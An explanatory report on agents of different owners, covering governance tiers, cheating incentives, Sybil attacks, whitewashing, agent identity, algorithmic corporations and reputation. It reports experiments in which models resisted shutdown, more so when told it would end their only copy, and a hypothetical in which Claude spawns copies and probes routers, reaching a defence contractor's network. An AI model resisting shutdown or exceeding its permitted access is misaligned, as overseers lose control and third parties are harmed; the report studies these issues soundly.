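# AI agents with different owners: reputation, deceptive communication, collusion, and rules for agents that can copy themselves

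## What changes when agents belong to different owners

AI agents are software systems that plan and act in several steps towards a goal. Most run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and they write code, answer customers, book travel and increasingly buy things. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent if it runs in a loop of planning, acting with the tools it has and observing what happened. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, so it isn't an agent.

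An agent's owner, which economists call the "principal", is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that others could hold accountable for its actions. When two agents deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty. An open system is a setting that agents of any owner can enter and leave, and where no single party governs all of them. The public internet is an open system, but an insurer's internal claims pipeline is not.

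Ownership determines who can fix a failed transaction between agents. If one owner runs both agents, the failure is a bug that the owner has the authority to repair. When the agents have different owners, one owner may profit from a failure that hurts the other.

Suppose a firm that makes laboratory refrigerators needs 2,000 temperature sensors by the end of the month and gives a purchasing agent a budget of $24,000 to buy them. The agent searches a public registry, where anybody can list an agent, and finds forty supplier agents that offer the right sensor, none of which it has dealt with before. Each entry gives a name, an internet address, a description of the goods and sometimes a score from earlier customers. Several of the forty may be one party posing as many (a Sybil attack), and some may have no sensors. The purchasing agent has to choose one, agree on terms and pay.

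Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. Reid and colleagues note that humans still negotiate for the suppliers, but they regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system.

### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules that they negotiate or accept from a platform. In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole system, and common rules bind only the participants who chose to adopt them. The category depends on where a firm deploys its agent, so the same purchasing agent could work in all three.

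In the first case, the sensors come from the firm's own warehouse, which has its own agent. The firm picks the model behind both agents, sets what each may do and reads both logs. It can make them exchange orders as forms with fixed fields instead of free text, so that an empty "delivery date" field stops the order. It can test the agents together before launch and cancel a bad order afterwards. Plenty still goes wrong at this tier (one study cited in the Gradient report attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination), but the firm has the authority to correct it.

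When the purchase moves to an online marketplace whose suppliers have all signed the operator's terms, the firm can no longer inspect the other agent's model, instructions or logs, and it can't test the two agents together unless the supplier agrees. Once the purchasing agent commits, the supplier may ship goods or hire subcontractors, and the firm can then reverse the deal only with the supplier's cooperation or through a formal dispute. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

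A marketplace can restore some of the control a firm loses when agents belong to different owners. It can tie each agent to a verified owner, keep a log that no participant can secretly alter, impose a cooling-off period before deals become final, and suspend offenders. Fixed forms help less than they did in the warehouse, because two companies can fill in the same field and mean different things by it. For example, one may use "deadline" for the day the sensors ship and the other for the day they arrive.

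The public registry lacks those replacements too. No operator has checked who owns the forty supplier agents or can remove one, and no dispute process binds them all. A supplier agent that takes the money and ships nothing can return next week under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. The firm has only its own controls left. It can cap what its purchasing agent spends, limit what the agent can do, treat every supplier message as untrusted input, and rehearse against hostile counterparties before going live. Reid and colleagues advise the firm to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. A firm that wants its agent to do more than a few locked-down tasks can instead join others in voluntary standards for identity and reputation, but Reid and colleagues judge most of that infrastructure immature.

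A single purchase can span more than one tier. If the purchasing agent finds a supplier in an open registry and pays by card, the card network's rules cover the payment, but no comparable rules cover the negotiation. Firms can also change tier without deciding to. A service desk that a company built for human customers becomes a system with several owners when a customer first sends an agent to it.

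Computer scientists worked on open multi-agent systems for decades before language models. One line of work sought a common language for agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body that dates from 1996, defined message types such as "propose" and "accept" with formal meanings, and Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, find the foundation's influence in a recent IBM protocol. Another line of work produced *electronic institutions*, which Carles Sierra, Pablo Noriega and colleagues in Spain modelled on a fish market. Buyers and sellers at a fish auction come and go, while the auction house fixes who may bid, when, and what a bid commits them to. An electronic institution does the same in software. It defines roles, the conversations open to each role and the obligations that result, and a go-between program blocks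 any message that breaks the rules. Owners decide how their agents work internally. This is close to federated governance, and it needs an operator whom all participants accept. It also needs messages that a program can check against a rule, but agents built on language models can write anything in ordinary English.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

*Hidden information* is anything relevant that one side knows before the deal and the other does not, such as what the sensors cost the supplier or whether it has any in stock. *Hidden action* is anything one side does after the deal that the other can't observe, such as skipping the quality test. The buyer needs a way to draw out or check hidden information, but hidden action calls for giving the supplier an incentive to behave well. Agents from different owners have both problems, partly by design. A2A, a widely adopted standard for messages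 between agents, is built on what the security analysis *A2ABreak* (2026) describes as "opaque execution", in which agents cooperate using declared abilities and exchanged data, without showing each other their reasoning, memory or tools. Companies have good commercial reasons for wanting this opacity.

A *game* is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. Suppose a good sensor is worth $12 to the firm and costs the supplier $9, a worthless reject costs the supplier $4, and the firm pays $10 per sensor in advance. On an order of 2,000, an honest sale earns the supplier $2,000 and leaves the firm $4,000 better off. Shipping rejects earns the supplier $12,000 and costs the firm $20,000. If the two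 will never deal with each other again and no court will intervene, a paid supplier does best to ship rejects, so the firm does best not to buy. This is an equilibrium because a firm that decided to buy would lose its money, and a supplier that decided to ship good sensors would still get no order. Both end up with nothing, although an honest trade would have benefited both.

In a *repeated game*, the same participants meet again and can respond to what happened before. Suppose the firm reorders every month as long as the supplier has never cheated it. How much this encourages honesty depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one dollar of profit from the next round. Honesty earns the supplier 2,000 + 2,000δ + 2,000δ² + … = 2,000/(1 − δ) dollars. Cheating earns $12,000 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays at least as well when 2,000/(1 −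 δ) ≥ 12,000, or δ ≥ 5/6.

The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be another round. For software agents, that chance probably matters more than patience. A supplier that can return under a new name doesn't lose future orders by cheating, so the buyer can no longer rely on the calculation above.

A *mechanism* is a rule, such as an auction or a vote, that turns what participants report or do into an outcome and payments. Suppose the purchasing agent collects sealed bids, buys from the lowest bidder and pays that bidder the second-lowest bid. If three suppliers have costs of $9, $10 and $11 a sensor and all bid their true cost, the $9 supplier wins and receives $10. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting the truth. This auction meets a strong version of that condition, because each supplier does best by bidding its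 true cost whatever the others bid. A supplier's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it receives, which is set by another supplier's bid. If it bids above its cost, it receives the same price when it wins and sometimes loses an order that would have made a profit. If it bids below its cost, the only extra orders it can win are ones that make no profit or a loss. This guarantee applies to each supplier acting alone, so suppliers can still gain by colluding. If the $10 supplier agrees not to bid, the $9 supplier receives $11, and the two can share the extra dollar.

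The theory above describes participants who choose whatever benefits them most, and language-model agents often don't. For example, they tend to agree with whoever sounds confident. But an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions or swap the model until the agent does what benefits the owner most, so the theory is still a fair guide to what a determined owner could achieve.

### What was running in late 2026

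Deals between agents of different owners were still uncommon in mid-2026, although the infrastructure for them had developed faster than its use. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly ran agents for internal work or tightly restricted customer-facing agents, and few connected several agents on purpose.

Two standards carry most of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. By August 2026 ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The foundation now hosts both standards. In A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other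 agents use the card to send it tasks. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the cards. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and some of its uses cross company lines. For example, Huawei's phone assistant can use it to start messages and calls in Tencent's WeChat.

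A signed card gives the purchasing agent only limited assurance. The signature ties the card to the holder of a particular key, but a fraudulent supplier can still sign a false description. A2A also has no procedure for admitting or expelling participants. Kang and Diponegoro checked A2A, MCP and three other standards for six governance functions, including membership, voting and audit, and found none of the functions fully present in any of the five. One of the standards, ERC-8004, does offer a shared place on a blockchain for identities and ratings.

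Card networks are extending their existing systems to agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to buy for them, and the shop and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. Mastercard wants these agents to pay with stand-in numbers for the customer's card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). It has also formed partnerships with OpenAI and Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*, from late November, describes a newer, separate flow for payments between agents, meant for very small and very frequent transactions.

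The x402 protocol is designed for those tiny payments. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, using a previously unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent asks a server for something, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports, using figures from the analytics company Chainalysis, that by the third quarter of 2026 x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, its main blockchain, and that over 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

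Most of those payments are weak evidence of trade between agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base up to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They grouped wallets that showed signs of a link, such as a common source of funds, and checked whether the money left the group. In 21% of payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circled in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked group, which could mean fakery or the internal bookkeeping of a company that holds wallets for its customers. The remaining 15% may be independent trade. In dollars, the estimate of genuine trade ranges from about $188,000, which demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, to about $20.3 million, which they could not show to be manufactured.

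*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, started with the payers instead. Of $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains, about half remained after Hodge excluded self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with hardly any buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The true share could be higher, because the test relies on agents' payments varying in size and so misses agents that buy the same thing repeatedly, but this is still a very small economy.

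Both analyses are limited by the same gap in the records. An x402 payment shows which wallet paid and which received, but not who controls them. Owners can declare an agent's address in a public registry, but Hodge found that most don't, and nobody verifies the declarations that are made. If the purchasing agent pays for its sensors this way and the box arrives empty, the payment record gives the firm only the seller's wallet address.

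## What counts as one agent

After its failed sensor purchase, the firm has a wallet address but can't tell from it which agent cheated. Whoever controls the wallet may control a hundred others, or may have bought this one last week. Before the firm can avoid, blame or sue "the supplier's agent", it has to decide which of at least six things that phrase refers to.

| What "the agent" can mean | In the supplier's case |
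|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model, which the supplier rents from an AI company along with thousands of other customers |
| Configuration and memory | The supplier's instructions, price list, tool permissions and notes on past deals |
| Running instance | The one process that is negotiating with the purchasing agent right now |
| Registered identity | The name and cryptographic key in the public registry |
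| Lineage | The agent the supplier first launched, together with every working copy descended from it |
| Owner | The company that receives the money |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that mixing up these levels leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For example, a certificate for a running process proves that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

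### Four hard cases

Suppose the supplier's agent has two years of good reviews, and the supplier then replaces the model behind it with a cheaper one. The name, key and memory stay the same, and the signature on the agent card is still valid. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would call this the same agent as long as someone with the authority to approve the change had done so. It defines an agent as its identity, its memory and the code that runs it, and treats the model as a replaceable part. This definition suits the supplier, whose unfinished orders carry over, better than it suits the buyer. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a new model inherits most of an agent's stored memories and goals but may use them differently, so the old reviews partly describe a model that is no longer in use. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapping in an altered or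 malicious model as an attack on agent identity.

The configuration can also be lost while the model stays the same. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), some agents lost the standing instructions that held them to their assigned persona. They could carry on a conversation that seemed appropriate, yet identify themselves as Claude, the underlying model, when asked who was talking. The study covers one model family and one software setup, so nobody knows how common this is, but it shows that a smooth conversation is weak evidence that the same agent is still talking.

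Suppose the supplier sells its registered identity. The buyer gets the key, and perhaps the memory and configuration too, so counterparties see no difference. But the new owner has different incentives to behave well. A buyer who plans to cheat once and leave can pay a lot for an identity with two years of honest reviews.

A third case is a fork in mid-contract. The agent has agreed to deliver 2,000 sensors when its owner copies it, memory included. Both copies now have a record of making the deal, and either could ask for the payment. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* distinguishes migration, in which one agent moves to a new host or model, from replication, but the purchasing agent can't tell from the messages which of the two has happened. It needs the debt to attach to something that doesn't split when the software does, such as the owner. (How copies should share obligations among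 themselves is a harder matter, which belongs with the rules for agents that multiply.)

Finally, a thousand instances may share one key, which is common practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. If one of the thousand instances orders the wrong goods, the log shows which key placed the order but not which instance, and the owner can't revoke the key without stopping the other 999. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, its own ID and attaching information about the wider system to it. Separate IDs help an honest owner keep track of instances, but they don't stop a dishonest owner from running two copies under one ID. Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can prevent this without tying the ID to a particular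 piece of hardware.

Which unit to treat as one agent depends on what the counterparty wants. A refund has to come from the owner. A forecast of the next delivery depends on the model and configuration as well as the owner, and an engineer who wants to stop a fault has to find the instance. A stranger sees the registered identity, which is useful only to the extent that it helps them find the owner, model, configuration, and instance.

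### One party, many names

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days in January 2026. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site had no rate limit, so anyone could register millions of agents with a short program. Humans could also post as "agents", since the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI.

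The figure of 17,000 counts owner accounts, so the number of people could be lower. A few owners may also have held most of the agents, which the average doesn't show. Owning 88 agents is acceptable, but presenting them as independent participants, for example to outvote others or to praise oneself, is a *Sybil attack*. The database also held every agent's access token, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as effectively the agent's proof of identity. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones.

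Better cryptography would have protected the tokens, but it wouldn't have helped with the counting. A signature can show that today's message comes from a holder of the same key as yesterday's, but not that two keys have different holders. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a network can't establish this without a trusted authority, except under conditions that no large system meets.

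Douceur's model assumes conditions that favor the defenders. Every message arrives, and nobody can break the encryption or jam the network. Each honest party presents one identity, while dishonest parties present as many as they can. A participant can learn about strangers from a trusted authority, its own tests, or other participants. Douceur removes the authority and examines what participants can learn from the other two sources.

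The only test that can show that two strangers are separate agents is a task that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose the purchasing agent sends each of the forty suppliers a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check, and gives them one minute to solve it. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the honest supplier with the least computing power. An attacker with ρ times that supplier's computing power can solve ⌊ρ⌋ puzzles (ρ rounded down) in the minute and pass as ⌊ρ⌋ suppliers. If the weakest supplier is a small firm with a laptop, an attacker that rents hardware 500 times as fast can pass as 500 suppliers, and making the puzzles harder would exclude the small firm before the attacker.

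The purchasing agent must also test all the suppliers at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, free its computer and come back under another name, as many times as it likes. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the agent can ask each supplier to hold a large block of unique data and keep checking that it is still there. However, this ties up most of an honest supplier's disk.

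Letting participants vouch for newcomers makes it easier for one attacker to hold many identities. Suppose everyone accepts a newcomer once 20 accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker with 21 times the minimum resources can pass enough tests to get 20 identities accepted, and those can vouch for any number of invented ones. Even an attacker with the minimum resources can get extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. It shows one name to the first 20 participants, another to the next 20, and so on. Among 10,000 honest participants, it collects 500 identities, each with enough vouchers.

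Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can establish distinct identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are tested simultaneously, and each identity is vouched for by more parties than there are dishonest ones. The proofs are only a few lines long and hard to fault, but they don't establish how much damage a given system can withstand. If a system works as long as no more than a fraction φ of identities are bad, and each attacker can present *g* identities, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/*g* of bad participants. That may be enough where attackers are few or have little to gain.

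Some systems that seem to have no authority rely on an outside one. A network that identifies computers by internet address relies on the body that allocates addresses, and one that uses keys built into chips relies on the chip maker. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 later papers by approach and found that about half either proposed certification by a trusted party or stated the problem without solving it.

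Douceur opens his paper with a remark by Judith Donath that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to limit the number because somebody had to write each persona's messages, but language-model agents largely remove that limit.

*Whitewashing* is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A whitewasher needs only one new identity at a time, whereas a Sybil attacker needs many at once, so an entry test that takes a minute adds only a minute to each of the whitewasher's frauds. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but this hurts honest newcomers and changes the value of a good reputation.

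### Thin and thick identity

Even a trusted authority must decide what to register. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two aims. *Thin identity* ties every action of an AI system to a human owner. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with stable and coherent goals.

In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. Thin identity would let the FBI trace each action to the humans behind it, while thick identity would let it determine how many agents there were and which one was responsible.

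Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity often won't be enough, though it seems to be for the sensor buyer. Owners may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. When an employee commits a crime that the employer could not have prevented, the law punishes the employee. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish agents too, by taking away resources they need.

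A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. In one thought experiment, a legal system blames Anna for whatever she or her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, punishing only one achieves little, and Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

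Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research experiments in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told it would end their only copy. This might mean that some models treat a copy's survival as their own. But the effect was fairly small and came from a change of wording in a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how copies would behave over months of trading. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internals, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

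### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It is meant to produce thick identity without anybody having to measure goals. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require it to disclose its owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

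An A-corp acts only through cryptographic keys. The owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which issues limited tokens to other agents. One instance might get permission to read network settings and another to spend up to $100. A counterparty checks the token against a public registry and doesn't need to know which instance is using it. Whatever an agent does with a valid token counts as the company's act, and the company can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

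This approach handles most of the hard cases. After a fork, the company still owes the sensors, whichever copy made the deal. A thousand instances can each have their own token. The register would show a sale but not a change of model, although the company would be liable for the results of that change.

Thin identity follows almost directly, since every valid act can be traced to a company and every company to its owners. People already use the technology every day to verify websites and manage workplace accounts. The weak point is limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as a default because it would encourage people to adopt the A-corp form. A fraudulent supplier could put $500 into an A-corp, take $20,000 for worthless sensors, pay the money out and let the company fail. They reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or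 is used to hide fraud. That helps if a court can reach the owner and the owner has money left.

The argument for thick identity has more steps, and each is open to challenge. It starts from the premise that AI agents pursue goals and respond to disincentives. Critics may call this anthropomorphic. Arbel and colleagues answer that they mean only behaviour, and they offer an online simulation in which language models act differently as legal penalties change. This is a fair answer, but the argument also depends on those goals staying stable for as long as the company operates, which reacting to a penalty in a simulation doesn't show.

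The next premise is that agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and would hold both through the A-corp, so a fine would make those goals harder to pursue. But the humans own the company, and Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked the agents' private goals might take the assets out and close it. The premise also fails if agents can get computing power elsewhere. Partly for this reason, they want the law eventually to require agents to act through A-corps and to require businesses to check agents' credentials.

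They infer from these premises that a manager will give wide powers only to agents that share its goals, because any other agent would spend the company's money on something else. Suppose one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the second's permissions, it might let the second research taxis but not buy tickets. Over time, the company should come to act like a single agent with coherent goals.

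A manager may misjudge other agents or not know its own goals. Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to address this. They argue that companies that give their keys to the wrong agents will lose their assets and disappear, leaving the coherent ones. But selection takes time, and outsiders bear some of the losses in the meantime. Selection also favors companies that keep their money, and where enforcement is weak, those may not be the ones that obey the law.

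Other objections are that an agent might behave well until it is rich enough to do serious harm, or that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that authorities can see and seize registered assets, and that voters can tax A-corps and restrict what they do. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly serve criminals. LoPucki also worries that such businesses would register wherever the rules are loosest. Arbel and colleagues think governments could counter this by controlling access to markets and computing power.

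The forty suppliers raise a more immediate problem, because one party could open forty A-corps. Arbel and colleagues argue in a footnote that this is unlikely because each company costs money to register and fund, and splitting up a business makes it harder to run. They say this is why AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. That explains why an honest business wouldn't do it, but a party that profits from looking like forty suppliers has a reason to pay forty fees. A public list of owners would expose that party, but they also say that an A-corp's credential need not reveal the owner to a counterparty in ordinary dealings. The purchasing agent would need to learn at least that two suppliers have the same owner.

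The thin half of the proposal could work with existing tools and a new law, but the thick half is an untested prediction about how agents would organise themselves.

### Verified owners and unique humans

Thin identity doesn't require a new kind of company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes *identity binding*, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to licence plates. The link needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name until a court asks for it.

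*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users register with a central Provider and then register their agents, each linked to its user and device. Before contacting another agent, an agent must get a one-time key from the Provider, which checks whether the other agent's owner allows the contact. The two agents then communicate directly. The design assumes that an outside service has confirmed that each user is human. It also assumes that the Provider follows the rules but may watch who contacts whom.

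Binding agents to their owner lets anyone who can see the links count the owner's agents, but it doesn't limit the number. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds a cryptographic proof that a verified legal entity stands behind each agent, so every new owner identity takes real-world money or effort. How much depends on how hard it is to create a legal entity. Arbel and colleagues point out that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Binding an agent to such a company identifies the company but not its owners.

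*Proof of personhood* establishes that an account holder is a real person who has not already enrolled, ideally without revealing who that person is. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for telling people from AI online. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes the three parties involved as the user, an issuer that checks the user, and the service that accepts the credential. Some systems check uniqueness by scanning the iris.

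This doesn't carry over directly to agents because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes, an agent has no body to scan and copying its abilities costs almost nothing. A personhood credential can only limit the humans behind the agents. If each of the forty suppliers had to show a different credential, the purchasing agent would know that forty people were involved, unless one party had rented the other thirty-nine credentials. It still wouldn't know whom to sue. Owner binding can supply a defendant, but one person may control several bound companies. Reid and colleagues recommend combining the two by allowing each human at most one root credential and linking every agent to a human in a way that shows when two agents are linked to the same human.

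Such links reduce owners' privacy. Anyone who can tell that two agents have the same owner can also piece together that owner's purchases, and a competitor would pay for that information. Iris scans create a record that people can't change if it leaks. Existing identity checks mostly rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, so they exclude people who lack them, and Reid and colleagues doubt that these checks scale easily. People who run agents on their own machines have no obvious issuer to turn to.

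Credentials are also difficult to withdraw, because without a central service in touch with everyone who might check a credential, no one can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits a short session better than an agent that runs for months. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted body yet issues them to agents.

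## When a good name keeps an agent honest

A buyer that can't find out who owns an agent can still look at how the agent's registered identity has behaved. In the earlier example, a supplier that expected monthly orders from one firm did best to ship good sensors if its discount factor was at least 5/6. Reputation extends this reasoning from one customer to all of them. If the supplier cheats one firm and others hear about it, they stop buying too, so the supplier may have reason to be honest even with a customer it will never sell to again.

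The argument has four premises:

- Other buyers find out how the supplier behaved.
- The record stays with the supplier.
- A better record brings in more business.
- The supplier values that future business enough to give up a quick gain for it.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which self-interested players help each other only if later partners can find out how they behaved. Strangers meet in pairs, and one of each pair can give up *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. If only the two participants see what happened, nobody helps, because helping can't change how anyone treats them later. If everyone sees it, or if recipients announce it truthfully, players can refuse to help anyone who has refused before. A player who helps then loses *c* now and gains *b* a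 round later, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. The game must also have no known last round. Otherwise nobody helps in the last round, which removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even when all these conditions hold, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to help.

Real marketplaces seldom see what happened. A platform knows that a buyer complained about the sensors but not whether they were bad. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a platform that sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. When it cut sellers' scores in strict proportion to complaints, honest sellers kept only 91% of their sales. A rule that ignored complaints up to the usual rate of mistakes let them keep all of their sales, but it also gave dishonest sellers a small allowance. A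 perfectly calculating seller could invent about 2% of the claims it added to its listings without any penalty, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. (Deliberately false feedback is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

Buyers' agents seem to take records into account. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) showed five small open models a stranger's public score before a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and ordinary instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. But a seller's current claims also influence agents. When Yang and colleagues asked four models to choose between an honest listing and the same listing padded with invented features, every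 model picked the padded one at least 80% of the time.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

A supplier's record stays with it only as long as it keeps its name. To make it unprofitable to cheat and then take a new name (whitewashing), buyers have to treat new names worse than established ones, by enough to outweigh the profit from cheating.

Suppose the sensor supplier's discount factor is 0.95 a month, and buyers give a new name only small trial orders that earn it nothing. The supplier's honest profit of $2,000 a month is worth $40,000 today, and cheating on one order brings in an extra $10,000. The trial period must last at least six months to make cheating and restarting under a new name unprofitable. An honest newcomer goes through the same six months and loses about a quarter of what its business would otherwise be worth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trial must last eight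 months and costs the newcomer more than half of that value. With a discount factor of 5/6, no trial period is long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large number of players with finite lives who meet at random, can change identity whenever they like and occasionally make mistakes. It proves that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, and that no equilibrium sustains significantly more. The proof depends on the mistakes. Players who never made any could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if a newcomer cheated, and would never have to act on the threat, but in this model the first mistake would set off the punishment.

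Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which let buyers trust newcomers but shut out honest traders who expect to earn little. Another option is a free pseudonym that each person can get only once. This removes the burden on newcomers, but somebody has to check that nobody gets a second one, which brings back the difficulties described above.

Waiting is a weak form of dues for software agents. The six-month figure assumes that a cheat starts its next trial only after dropping its old name. But an owner could put five spare names through their trials in advance, at almost no cost, and switch to one of them after each fraud. A fee or deposit for each name avoids this problem, because five names then cost five times as much as one.

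Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people who use a pseudonym still want others to think well of them under it, even though they can lessen any disgrace by changing it. That desire may restrain a human trader who writes every message personally, but it seems less likely to restrain someone who runs forty supplier agents from a script.

### Why a better name can make cheating more tempting

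A supplier with a long and excellent record has the most to lose by cheating, but it also gets the largest orders, so it could steal the most. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a model to work out which incentive is stronger.

In the model, an agent's reputation has a level *F*, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity *M*, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine the volume *v*, the amount of money customers entrust to the agent in each round. In the numerical examples *v* = √(*FM*), so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume.

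In each round the agent either serves its customers honestly or cheats them. Honest service earns a fee *f* per dollar of volume, and the agent also chooses how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now but improves later ratings. An agent that cheats takes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed reset cost, and starts again under a new name with a low level and maturity. The discount factor, written δ earlier, is β here.

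The comparison is simplest when scores hardly move from one round to the next. An agent that stays honest forever then earns *fv*/(1 − β) in today's money. One that cheats gets θ*v* at once, minus the reset cost, plus whatever its new name will earn. Each extra dollar of volume therefore adds *f*/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of cheating. Without a stake, a better reputation raises the temptation to cheat when

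θ(1 − β) > *f*.

The sensor supplier fits this formula. On a $20,000 order it earns $2,000 honestly or $12,000 by cheating, so *f* is 0.1 and θ is 0.6. The switch therefore comes at β = 5/6, the same threshold as before.

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, which puts the switch at a β of about 0.914. Their reset cost is 0.05 and a new name starts with a volume of 0.01, both measured against a maximum volume of 1. For an agent at full volume, the limiting case in which scores don't move at all gives these values:

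| | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest forever | 0.600 | 1.200 |
| Cheat once, then stay honest under a new name | 0.655 | 0.661 |
| Better choice | Cheat | Stay honest |

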